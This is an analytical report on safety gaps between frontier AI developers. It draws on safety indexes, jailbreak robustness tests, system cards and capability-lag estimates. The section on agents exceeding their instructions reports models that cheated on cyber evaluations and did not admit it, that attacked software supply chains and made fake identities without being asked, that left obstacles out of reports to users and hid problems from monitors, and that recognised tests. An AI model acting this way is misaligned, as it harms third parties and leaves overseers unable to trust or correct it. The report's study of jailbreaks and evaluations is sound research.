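Meta's latest gains were in documentation and process. Between the last two editions, its grade rose from D+ to C- for safety frameworks, from D to D+ for risk assessment and for governance, and from D- to D+ for information sharing. Meta had published a more detailed framework, done more internal and external testing, and extended its bug bounty program to cover catastrophic risks. Reviewers also noted that its attitude to the risks of advanced AI had shifted after a change of leadership.

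The later version of Meta's framework still has large gaps. Reviewers called its treatment of chemical and biological risks inadequate, and noted that Meta keeps its thresholds secret and that the framework gives the board no power over deployment. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), the web version of the December edition, had praised the earlier framework for "clear thresholds". Meta earned a higher grade for the later version, although reviewers could no longer see the thresholds.

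Meta's overall score rose, but its grade for current harms, the domain closest to what users experience, fell from D+ to D-. One reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety, and the panel also considered incidents with Meta's sexual companion chatbots.

Meta rose from sixth place to fourth partly because of how its rivals scored. It would have placed fourth even if its score had stayed at 1.10, because the next company scored 0.88.

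### Why xAI fell

xAI's fourth place in December 2025 was never very secure, since only 0.19 points separated it from Alibaba in eighth. Its score then nearly halved, and it came seventh.

xAI's grades fell from C to D for information sharing, from D to F for governance, from D+ to D for safety frameworks and from D to D- for risk assessment. Reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. They complained that xAI had published no data on whether its models could automate AI research and that nobody at the company had defined authority to act when a model crossed a threshold, and one reviewer called the thresholds "effectively non-binding" as a result.

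The sexualised images that Grok made in January 2026 can explain only a small part of the fall in xAI's overall score. Reviewers counted them against xAI, but its grade for current harms was already an F in December 2025. An F covers averages below 0.7, so even a drop from the top of that range to zero would have lowered the overall score by 0.12 points, less than a quarter of the fall.

xAI's newest framework, which removed its numeric limits, isn't part of the explanation either. It took effect on 30 June 2026, and the institute had stopped collecting evidence on 3 June. Grok 4.5 and 4.6 also came too late to count.

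Later events could raise or lower xAI's grade. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*, xAI and Meta were among six companies that signed a voluntary White House accord in September, promising internal controls and outside assessments. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the White House had since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Reviewers had faulted almost every company for lacking an independent review of its safety evaluations, so hiring an auditor ought to earn xAI marks, even if Grok refuses no more requests than before.

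### Mistral's last place

Mistral, the leading European developer, received an F in five domains and a D- for information sharing. It has published no safety framework, scored poorly on the safety benchmarks and did not answer the survey. Reviewers found it the most dismissive of the nine companies about severe risks from advanced AI. It also sells AI for defence, citing European sovereignty, but disclaims responsibility for how customers use it.

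Meta scored a full point higher than Mistral, although Mistral signed all three chapters of the EU's code of practice and Meta signed none. Signing the code is one of the ten information-sharing indicators, so it can raise a score only slightly. Mistral's low score for conduct is consistent with *Same Model, Different Weakness*, which found that Mistral's Pixtral models were the easiest to jailbreak in both generations.

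### How much of the change is real

The largest changes between editions coincided with companies' decisions about whether to answer the survey. Meta didn't answer in December 2025 but did in July 2026. xAI answered in every earlier edition but not in July 2026, when Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't answer either.

In the first edition, a company that ignored the survey lost one grade step in a single domain, which lowered its overall score by about 0.05 points. The indirect loss is probably larger, because 16 of the 35 survey questions and three of the four governance indicators concern whistleblowing policies. Only Anthropic and OpenAI publish such a policy, so reviewers have little to grade when any other company skips the survey.

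Governance and information sharing are the two domains that depend most on companies volunteering information. Based on the range of scores that each letter grade covers, they account for between 0.17 and 0.43 of the 0.52 points xAI lost. Some of that loss may reflect silence more than worse conduct. But Z.ai answered the survey both times and still fell from D to F on governance, so a company can drop that far even when it responds. An index of practices can also reasonably mark companies down for refusing to answer questions about safety, since refusing is itself a kind of conduct.

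The indicators also changed, from 42 in the first edition to 35 in the December 2025 edition. The July 2026 edition kept those 35 and added two on current harms, covering major safety incidents and military use. The last two editions are therefore much easier to compare with each other than with the first.

Despite the additions, some lagging companies improved their grades for current harms. Z.ai rose from D to C- and Alibaba from D+ to C-, while DeepSeek fell from D+ to D-. CAISI's tests also found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 harder to jailbreak and hijack than DeepSeek's V4. Judged only on how their models behave, Z.ai and Alibaba appear to have improved, but both lost ground overall, mainly because their risk-assessment grades fell to F.

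Changes to the review panel can't easily explain the widening either. Six reviewers served in both of the last two editions, two left and one joined. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check whether the new reviewer graded harshly. But if one of the seven reviewers had graded every company a full grade lower, every score would have dropped by 0.14, and the leaders' scores fell by only 0.04. To explain the widening, the new reviewer would have had to grade the lagging companies especially harshly.

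DeepSeek's scores are a stronger reason for doubt. They went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then down to 0.47 within a year, although the company still had no published safety framework. In December 2025 the institute credited its employees with speaking out more about severe risks and the company with contributing to standards, which hardly seems enough to explain a 0.65-point rise. Reviewers who have almost nothing to read can probably give very different scores from one edition to the next. Without DeepSeek, the gap between the top three and the other four widened by 0.13 instead of 0.20.

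Chinese companies are also hard to grade because they work under different rules. Chinese regulators require security assessments and registration before some launches, so a company may do safety work that it never publishes. The institute gives reviewers a briefing on Chinese law to correct for this. It also warns that the grades of the Chinese companies without a framework largely reflect their regulatory environment rather than their own initiative.

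The institute isn't a neutral observer. Its president, Max Tegmark, who invited the first panel, said in December 2025 that American AI companies "remain less regulated than restaurants" (The American Bazaar). The Future of Life Institute's newsletter *Wrapping up 2025* (2025) presented that month's index and also announced the results of a creative contest called "Keep the Future Human". One information-sharing indicator records whether a company endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another tracks the company's stance on safety regulation. Several reviewers lead advocacy groups or have campaigned on the same risks.

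A reader who thinks these fears are exaggerated could reasonably discount those indicators and the existential-safety domain. Discounting them would change the absolute grades more than the trend. The five lagging companies received an F for existential safety in both editions, and two of the leaders moved from D to D+. Judging by the letter grades, the domain contributed about 0.03 of the gap's 0.20-point growth. The institute's views were also much the same in December as in July, and a constant bias can't explain a change in the gap.

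### Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT run a narrower index, which scores developers out of 100 on how much they disclose about their main models. It covers 15 areas, including training data, computing power, access to the model and monitoring after release. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), a Brazilian press report, gives the average scores for all three editions as 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40 in 2025.

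The 18-point fall overstates the decline in companies' openness. The 2025 edition added questions on data acquisition, usage and monitoring, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Adding companies with low scores lowers the average even if no other developer discloses less. However, the researchers report that companies have become less open about training data, computing power and the effects of their models after release.

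xAI shared the lowest score, 14 points, with the image-generation company Midjourney. IBM scored 95, while Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Amazon were in the middle group. Anthropic's first place for safety practices therefore doesn't carry over to disclosure about how it builds its models. Exame also lists Meta and DeepSeek among the developers that publish their weights but score poorly. A company can give away a finished model and reveal little about its training.

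These figures can't show whether the gap between the top scorers in Stanford's index and xAI is narrowing, because xAI has only one score. The two indexes also aren't fully independent, since the Future of Life Institute used Stanford's 2024 results as an indicator in the first edition of its own index.

Companies that signed the EU's code of practice tended to score slightly higher on Stanford's index. The code may have encouraged them to disclose more, or companies that already disclosed a lot may have found it easier to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which leaves out the copyright and transparency commitments closest to what Stanford measures.

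## Whether the leading developers' own safety keeps rising

The three companies that lead the AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, haven't become safer on every measure. The best-guarded models have become much harder to jailbreak for help with biological weapons, but OpenAI's recent models refuse most other harmful requests about as reliably as its models did several releases ago. The companies have weakened their promises to pause development, and some of their agents now do things that nobody authorised.

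### How long an expert needs to break a model

AISI has tested more than 30 leading systems since November 2023. It has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of malicious requests, for every system whose safeguards it has attacked. Success rates can't distinguish between systems that all eventually fail, so AISI records how long its experts needed to find each jailbreak.

| Period | Model | Type of request | Expert time |
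|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–2025 | Leading model, unnamed | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Six months later | Leading model, unnamed | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Late 2025 | Unnamed | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| Late 2025 | Unnamed | Other harmful content | 10 minutes |
| Mid-2026 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 | Cyberattacks | Often within hours |

The first two rows come from AISI's trends report. The time an expert needed to break the model rose from ten minutes to seven hours, roughly a fortyfold increase. For the earlier model, the expert only had to find and apply a publicly known weakness, while the later one required a new attack. AISI expects a novice would need far longer. It credits the rise to extra safety training, live monitoring of conversations and faster repair of known jailbreaks.

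AISI didn't say who made the two models. If different companies made them, part of the fortyfold rise is a difference between developers, not a change over time.

*State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by an AISI researcher, reported that in late 2025 an attacker still needed only ten minutes to get harmful content unrelated to biological misuse. Biological misuse had taken the same time on the earlier model. Developers had improved most where they had worked hardest. AISI found almost no sign that more capable models are safer. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about a tenth of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097).

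The GPT-5.6 figure comes from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). AISI tested the model's safeguards in several rounds and found universal jailbreaks for cyber requests in every one, including some that let the model work through long offensive tasks. The jailbreaks didn't seem to reduce the model's capabilities. OpenAI worked to block the ones AISI reported, but AISI expected further testing to find similar ones. During testing, OpenAI showed AISI the exact wording of its policy, its safety monitor's reasoning and its classifiers' verdicts. An attacker without that access would probably need longer to find such jailbreaks.

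That help may also explain why FAR.AI reached a different answer in the same month. It counted a jailbreak as universal if it worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI found none for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models, or for Claude Fable 5, and estimates that an attacker using its tools would need over $14,000 to find one. Those tools automatically combine known techniques, and FAR.AI's headline figures assume an attacker who makes little effort. GPT-5.6 Sol seems well protected against someone with public techniques and a modest budget, but much less so against a skilled team that can see how the filters react.

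Google's safety over time is the hardest of the three to track. Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly on FAR.AI's leaderboard, but a single result can't establish a trend. The models in AISI's series are anonymous, so it's unclear whether any of them were Google's.

### The layers around the model

OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 gives the most detailed account of how a leading developer now handles biology and cyber requests. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous ones. In the two larger versions, Sol and Terra, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity while it writes. If that activity suggests a harmful answer, the system pauses the output while a second check decides whether to block it. Separately, a fast classifier scans every conversation for biology and cyber topics and sends relevant content to a specially trained reasoning model, which can also block the answer. OpenAI can restrict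 or ban accounts that keep probing, and it reserves some sensitive abilities for vetted researchers.

OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With the outer safeguards off, the model solved 83.0% of the tasks in the CyberGym benchmark under the best attack found, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the same attack solved 10.0% in the first round and none after OpenAI added defences. OpenAI built those defences in response to this attack, so the zero is weaker evidence that they would stop other attacks.

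The filters also work better on biology than on hacking. On difficult cases chosen by OpenAI, the monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology material and 80.6% of the dangerous cyber material. Hacking is harder to filter without blocking honest users because a defender's ordinary work looks a lot like an attacker's. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July 2026, it ran into the guardrails of American models and used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 instead, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026).

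OpenAI's refusal training for cyber requests has improved too. In its own tests, the score on prompts taken from real use rose from 92.8% for GPT-5.5 to 98.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI then trained GPT-6 Astra, its flagship from September 2026, to refuse a wider range of borderline requests from accounts it had flagged as high risk, and retested the model against jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. Astra's safeguards also have to contain greater cyber capabilities, since OpenAI reported that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench.

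Developers and testers still have no common scale for such results. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted one and is taking comments until 21 December. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the draft scale rates each jailbreak from zero to three on how much ability it gives an attacker, how many kinds of attack it covers, and how easy it is to find and to use. The ability score depends on what the attacker could already get elsewhere, including from less guarded models. This would make the scale awkward for tracking a safety gap, because as lagging developers release more capable models with weak safeguards, a jailbreak of a leading model would get a lower rating even if the leader had fixed nothing.

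### Ordinary harmful requests

Outside biology and hacking, OpenAI's safety results have stayed flat. In the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI published results for several generations of its models on the same difficult prompts, without any outer filters. The table converts these results into failure rates, so lower is safer. OpenAI chose prompts that its earlier models had struggled with, so the rates are much higher than users would normally see.

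| Type of content | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crime | 4.5% | 2.5% | 2.9% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| Non-violent crime | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 3.8% |
| Hate | 19.2% | 7.3% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 1.8% |
| Self-harm | 7.4% | 3.9% | 1.3% | 8.3% | 5.5% |
| Sexual content involving minors | 8.4% | 5.2% | 3.4% | 6.2% | 2.7% |
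| Gore | 20.0% | 12.3% | 16.9% | 20.0% | 29.2% |

OpenAI's models improved up to GPT-5.4, then GPT-5.5 did worse in every category except hate. GPT-5.6 Sol recovered some of the loss. Several of these changes are small in absolute terms. The gore scores are consistent with a set of 65 prompts, which would make the rise from 20.0% to 29.2% only six more bad answers. OpenAI also replayed real ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.6 Sol and predicted about as many violations overall as with GPT-5.5.

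Biology refusals, measured the same way, got slightly worse because the newer model refuses far fewer harmless requests. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers to 3.9% of the most severe biology requests and refused 30.4% of harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol gave unsafe answers to 5.7% of the severe requests and refused only 1.1% of the harmless ones. OpenAI can accept that trade because its filters provide a second check, but a company without good filters couldn't do so safely. If the monitor missed 5.2% of dangerous biology material and its misses were independent of the model's, only about 0.3% of severe requests would get past both. The true figure is probably higher, since a prompt that gets past the model may well get past the monitor too.

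A later release, GPT-6.2, regressed in a different way. Its jailbreak resistance fell during development, according to passages from OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (17 November 2026) that the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI adjusted which high-risk requests the models refuse, and thezvi judged that this partly fixed the problem.

Anthropic's record is shorter but better. In the same test that showed Kimi's improvement, Tong and colleagues found that jailbreaks worked far less often on Claude Haiku 4.5 than on the older Claude 3.5 Haiku. But a newer generation of Claude models resisted image-based attacks no better than the one before.

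### Promises to pause

The leaders' formal commitments have become weaker. Anthropic had promised to pause development of a model if it didn't have adequate safeguards for it, but dropped that promise in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Transformer reported in *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026). The policy relies on safety roadmaps and published risk reports.

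Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) gives the motive in its title. The competitive condition has some logic, since a company that stops while an equally capable rival continues loses ground, and the dangerous capability arrives anyway, perhaps from a developer with worse safeguards. But a pledge that applies only when the company is comfortably ahead won't apply in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Every other developer can make the same argument, so each can wait for the others to stop first.

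Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reports that, according to reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts".

After its agents reached outside systems during tests, OpenAI briefly stopped training its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports. In late September it also held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what it had done. Those decisions cost OpenAI money during a race with Anthropic. But OpenAI made them voluntarily, after things had gone wrong, and nothing obliges it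 or a competitor to do the same next time.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Until recently, the main worry was that users would misuse models. Agents have made it necessary to also measure how often a model doing a legitimate task breaks the limits set for it.

In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it tested sometimes cheated on its cyber evaluations. It defined cheating as taking a prohibited or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. According to Axios, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. When AISI questioned the models afterwards, they often failed to admit it. METR, a non-profit that assesses AI capabilities, caught GPT-5.6 Sol cheating on software tasks more often than it caught any other public model it had tried in the same environment, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. OpenAI reported in its card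 for GPT-5.6 that the model went beyond what users had asked for more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely.

OpenAI presented GPT-6 Astra as a fix for GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to exceed what it was authorised to do. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* quotes OpenAI's report that Sol went beyond the authorised target 48% of the time in one test, while Astra never did. OpenAI also said that Astra was less likely to take destructive actions in realistic office and browsing tasks.

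AISI's results pointed the other way. It tested a pre-release version of Astra entirely in simulation, with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on, against targets outside its task. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, according to The Next Web. Nobody had asked either model to do this. Socket, a security company with an interest in the subject, says Astra also created fake identities in some outside tests.

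Both sets of results can be right, because OpenAI and AISI tested the models in different situations, and a model can learn to respect a boundary in one kind of task without learning it in another. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so it depends on skill as well as willingness. Astra is much better at hacking. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that Astra broke into a hardened practice network built by AISI on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol's 6.3% may therefore leave out attacks that it started but couldn't finish. That is a reason to doubt that Astra is nearly five times as willing to attack, though the difference in completed attacks still matters to the people whose software would be attacked.

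GPT-6.2 Astra, the model OpenAI released after shelving GPT-6.1, scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports to users. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested and, in some tests, was better at keeping its written reasoning from revealing problems to a monitor. thezvi argues that equal scores from a model that recognises tests more often mean OpenAI is losing ground. That may be too strong, since a model could notice a test and behave no differently, but the increased recognition is a good reason to give the later scores less weight than the earlier ones.

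### Whether a leader's slip narrowed any gap

The leading developers' safeguards against helping with biological weapons have improved, and they are still far stronger than those of the weakest closed models. FAR.AI's cheapest general attack on Grok 4.5 cost $58, while its lower estimate for Claude and GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 200 times as much. Jailbreaks had low success rates against American models in CAISI's 2025 tests, which suggests that the lead predates the newest filters.

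OpenAI's refusals of cyber requests improved in its own tests but got worse on xAI's HackerBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol fulfilled more of the forbidden requests than GPT-5.5 did. This is the clearest case of a leading company getting worse relative to a rival, although Grok was already ahead on that test and OpenAI deliberately allows some of the work that xAI forbids.

Refusals of ordinary harmful requests have held steady at OpenAI and risen at Anthropic. Kimi caught up on that measure while Claude was improving too. Resistance to hijacking also appears to be rising, since OpenAI says Astra resists it much better than GPT-5.6 Sol did. CAISI found that attacks that worked on more robust models tended to work on weaker ones but not the reverse, so a leading developer's progress doesn't protect users of other developers' models.

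Safety commitments have weakened. When Anthropic, one of the leaders, weakened its policy, the gap with other developers could have narrowed. It mostly didn't, because xAI removed its own numeric limits a few months later. Meta closed some of the distance in the AI Safety Index, but mostly by raising its own score.

The size of the gap between developers in agents' unauthorised actions is unknown. AISI's published comparison of supply-chain attacks covers only two OpenAI models, and AISI names only one model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic when reporting cheating rates. The Gray Swan tracker compared more companies in December and found that GPT-6.2 Astra exploited loopholes least, far less than Grok 4.7 or Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, but exploiting a loophole in a test is much less serious than attacking a stranger's software. Test conditions also differ. According to OpenAI, AISI hadn't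 told the agents how they could use the open internet in the evaluation where they acted against real people. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) explains that AISI then stopped its riskiest cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing only around the start of October. OpenAI's figures look bad partly because outsiders have tested its agents so closely. DeepSeek's agents might do better or worse in the same simulation, and a low number of reported incidents doesn't show which.

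## What the gaps predict for future frontier systems

The record so far supports opposite forecasts about whether safety gaps will narrow. Moonshot's Kimi nearly matched Claude on one jailbreak test between two releases, while DeepSeek's V4 Pro was still vulnerable to a jailbreak written for the model before it. Which pattern becomes typical depends on what leads lagging developers to improve and whether those reasons outweigh the drawbacks.

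### Why the gaps might close

Developers publish safety methods and competitors copy them, as xAI did with OpenAI's training techniques. Filters are starting to spread the same way. The Next Web reports that Mistral has released Shieldstral, a small open-weight classifier that checks text and images against plain-language rules and, by Mistral's account, matches models seven times its size. A developer that can't afford to build its own filters can now download one.

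Much of what protects the leading developers' models isn't in their papers. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 chip-hours to attack its own safeguards, and a rival that copies the published methods still has to do that work on its own model. A free filter also protects a service only if the operator turns it on.

*Same Model, Different Weakness* offers the best numerical evidence that whole families of models are converging. The newer models' overall scores average English and Spanish prompts, but the older generation was tested only on English ones. This table of attack success rates therefore compares only the English results.

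| Model family | Older generation | Newer generation | Gap to Claude, older | Gap to Claude, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral's Pixtral | 62.4% | 50.5% | 51.7 points | 39.2 points |
| Alibaba's Qwen | 38.6% | 31.2% | 27.9 points | 20.0 points |
| OpenAI's GPT | 19.2% | 18.2% | 8.5 points | 6.9 points |
| Anthropic's Claude | 10.7% | 11.3% | – | – |

All three families moved closer to Claude, and the ratios fell too. The ratio between Qwen and GPT seemed to grow when the Spanish prompts were included, but in English it fell from 2.0 to 1.7. Claude got slightly worse, which accounts for a little of the narrowing. Some of Mistral's gain may also come from model size, because *Same Model, Different Weakness* compares the small Pixtral 12B with the much larger Pixtral Large.

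Business customers are another possible cause. A company whose agent reads outside email pays for the damage when somebody hijacks it, so it has a reason to buy a safer model or add protection, as Cisco advised after its test of R1. But weak safeguards haven't obviously driven customers away from DeepSeek. According to TechRepublic, V3.1 handled 97.5 million queries in its first four weeks on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, about 25% more than the American open-weight model in CAISI's comparison handled in its first month. Cloud hosts could screen models more strictly than individual customers do, but Microsoft offers Grok 4 despite finding it less aligned than other models it hosts. And when customers add their own guardrails, the developer has less reason to fix the model.

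Law might set a minimum safety standard. So far, American and European laws have led to fuller safety frameworks but have not set a maximum failure rate. California's heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. CAISI estimates that Z.ai's revenue was $105 million in 2025 and has doubled every year since 2022. At that pace, Z.ai would pass California's threshold in 2028 and face the heavier duties in 2029, if its models also used enough computing power.

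Governments could apply pressure sooner by testing models and publishing the results. In a Just Security article on Chinese AI, a former State Department official recalls that CAISI tested R1 within a week of its release, but the results went unpublished for months. The joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 came out one week after the model did. Publishing results that quickly would give a lagging developer bad publicity while its launch was still news. Chinese regulators could do more than the British or American government, but Graham Webster of Stanford notes in The Next Web that their rules target political content and social stability more than catastrophic misuse.

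There is less evidence that a maturing company hires safety staff and becomes more careful. Meta's rise in the AI Safety Index fits the idea, but Z.ai's record is mixed. Z.ai listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026 and was worth about $65 billion by July, roughly ten times its value at listing, yet it published no safety framework for GLM-5.2. A month later, it did delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights to strengthen its controls. xAI was far richer than Z.ai when Grok's safety team had two or three people, so money alone evidently isn't enough.

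### Why they might last

Safeguards take work and drive some users away. Hugging Face, for example, turned to GLM-5.2 when guardrails on American models hindered the investigation of a break-in. A lagging developer can attract these users by refusing less.

Better engineering makes safeguards less of a burden on users. GPT-5.6 Sol refuses far fewer harmless biology requests than GPT-5.4 did, but OpenAI relies on filters to make that safe. Filters cost money to run, and cheap models leave little money to pay for them. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long simulated cyberattack cost about $85 to run on Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and $1.19 on DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek checked every conversation with another large model, it would probably have to charge more or earn less.

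AISI also argues that publishing the weights of a dangerous model creates an irreversible risk, because the developer can't recall them. It weighs this against the benefits of open weights, which let users keep their data private, adapt the model and rely on it not to change, and which AISI's own researchers need for some safety work. Another reply to AISI's argument is that an old model's abilities are more or less fixed, while defenders keep improving. This is convincing for R1, but less so for a model that can already break into poorly maintained systems, because many of those systems stay unrepaired for years.

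Finally, developers tend to fix their most recent embarrassing failure. The clearest example is xAI, which made separate repairs after the antisemitic posts and the photographs edited to undress people. Even without a scandal, the leaders show a similarly uneven pattern. In the English results of *Same Model, Different Weakness*, the success rate of text-only attacks fell from 30.1% against OpenAI's older model to 17.7% against its newer one, while the success rate of attacks that included an image rose from 8.4% to 18.6%. OpenAI's overall score barely moved because the two changes nearly cancelled out. Claude's text results also improved and its image results also worsened, but by less.

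Fixing known jailbreaks can still strengthen safeguards over time. Faster fixes helped make the leading developers' biology safeguards much harder for AISI's experts to break, but biology was an area that developers and government testers had attacked persistently. In areas without such persistent testing, a company learns about the next weakness from the public.

### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month lag

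CAISI estimated an eight-month lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026. That puts it level with GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that AISI's cyber results put V4 Pro between GPT-5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5 from November, so the two governments' estimates roughly agree.

In September 2025, when GPT-5 was new, CAISI found that American models answered 8% of malicious requests under a common jailbreak. In May 2026, FAR.AI's attacks on V4 Pro succeeded 98 to 100% of the time. Taken at face value, these figures imply that for about eight months, anyone seeking criminal help from a model as capable as GPT-5 faced safeguards that usually held. After April 2026, they could use V4 Pro, whose safeguards almost always failed. V4 Pro will remain available because people have downloaded the weights. If the lag stays constant, each new level of capability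 will be available only with good safeguards for some months, and then without them.

The eight months may also overstate the protection. A closed model with weak safeguards ends the protected period just as an open-weight one does, and xAI had released Grok 4 a month before GPT-5. Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, scores Grok 4 at 147.4 and GPT-5 at 150.0, with overlapping margins of error. The little outside evidence on Grok 4's safeguards mostly suggested they were weak. If an attacker could easily have jailbroken it, there was hardly any protected period. Unlike DeepSeek, xAI could end the exposure by changing its service.

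The two failure rates measure different things because the tests used different attacks, requests and hosting. CAISI used one common jailbreak, while FAR.AI used three attacks, including one already known to work on V3.2, and reported no results for American models. A determined team would probably have pushed the American models' failure rate well above 8% too, since AISI has broken every system whose safeguards it has attacked.

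The type of attack can change which developer looks safer. Tong and colleagues found that Meta's Llama models seemed robust to direct requests but failed from several times to orders of magnitude more often under jailbreaks, which changed the safety ranking. The only like-for-like gap in this example is the one CAISI measured for R1-0528 in 2025. FAR.AI's result makes it unlikely that V4 Pro had closed much of that gap, but isn't enough to quantify what remains.

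### How long the lag is

Estimates of the capability lag range from three to ten months. The table puts them in order of publication.

| Source and date | What it compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight and best closed models, many benchmarks | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, nine benchmarks | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight and best closed models since January | 4 months |
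| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and American models, overall ability | 6 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, cyber benchmarks | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a lag in hacking ability of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so by its tests that lag shrank. Epoch's estimate of the general lag rose slightly, from three months to four. Together, these estimates show no steady trend.

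Small differences in score can change the estimated gap by months. In Epoch's data, Z.ai's GLM-5.1 scored 149.9 in April 2026, almost exactly GPT-5's score from eight months earlier. Kimi K2.6, released two weeks later, scored 151.6, which places it between GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro of November 2025. The difference between the two Chinese models is well within the margin of error.

The choice of benchmarks matters even more. CAISI included tests that developers couldn't have trained on. On one, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 78%, although the two were within three points of each other on two of the mathematics contests. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It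 also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because testers often run open models through outside hosts that may serve a degraded version. A lag of four to eight months is a reasonable working range.

AISI sees the lag between closed and open-weight models as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and repair weaknesses before attackers get similar ability without safeguards. It cautions that its estimate of the lag can't be used to predict how soon open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in hacking ability that Anthropic's Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026.

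### The least protected capable model

Averages can improve without making misuse any harder. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told TechCrunch, as The Next Web reports, that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". Somebody planning a crime doesn't need the best model. Any model that can do the job will do, so the attacker will choose the one that is easiest to misuse. The attacker's cost for a task is roughly

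*cost* = min over all models *i* able to do the task of (*s*ᵢ + *r*ᵢ),

where *s*ᵢ is the cost of getting past model *i*'s safeguards and *r*ᵢ is the cost of running it.

FAR.AI's July leaderboard provides figures for the formula. The cheapest general attack it lists cost $58 on Grok 4.5 and under $300 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, and FAR.AI estimated a cost of over $14,000 for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. If Google raised the cost of attacking Gemini to $14,000, the average for the four models would rise by more than $3,000, but an attacker could still attack Grok for $58. If xAI then did the same for Grok, the attacker could download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, provided either was good enough for the task.

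The strength of the argument depends on that condition. Many models can write a phishing email, including R1, whose weights have been public since January 2025, so no future improvement by any developer will make that crime much harder. Browser exploits are more difficult. The UK AISI and CAISI found in July 2026 that Kimi K3 never achieved full control of the target program in 41 attempts, while the most capable closed models averaged 20 successes. Only a few closed models could carry out attacks that difficult, and their safeguards were the obstacle to misuse.

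The group of capable models can grow quickly. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a report from 29 October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for six Firefox releases into working exploits before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 per release. The closed models' earlier scores come from a different test, so this result doesn't prove that GLM-5.3 would have beaten them, but it does show that serious exploit work had become possible with downloadable weights.

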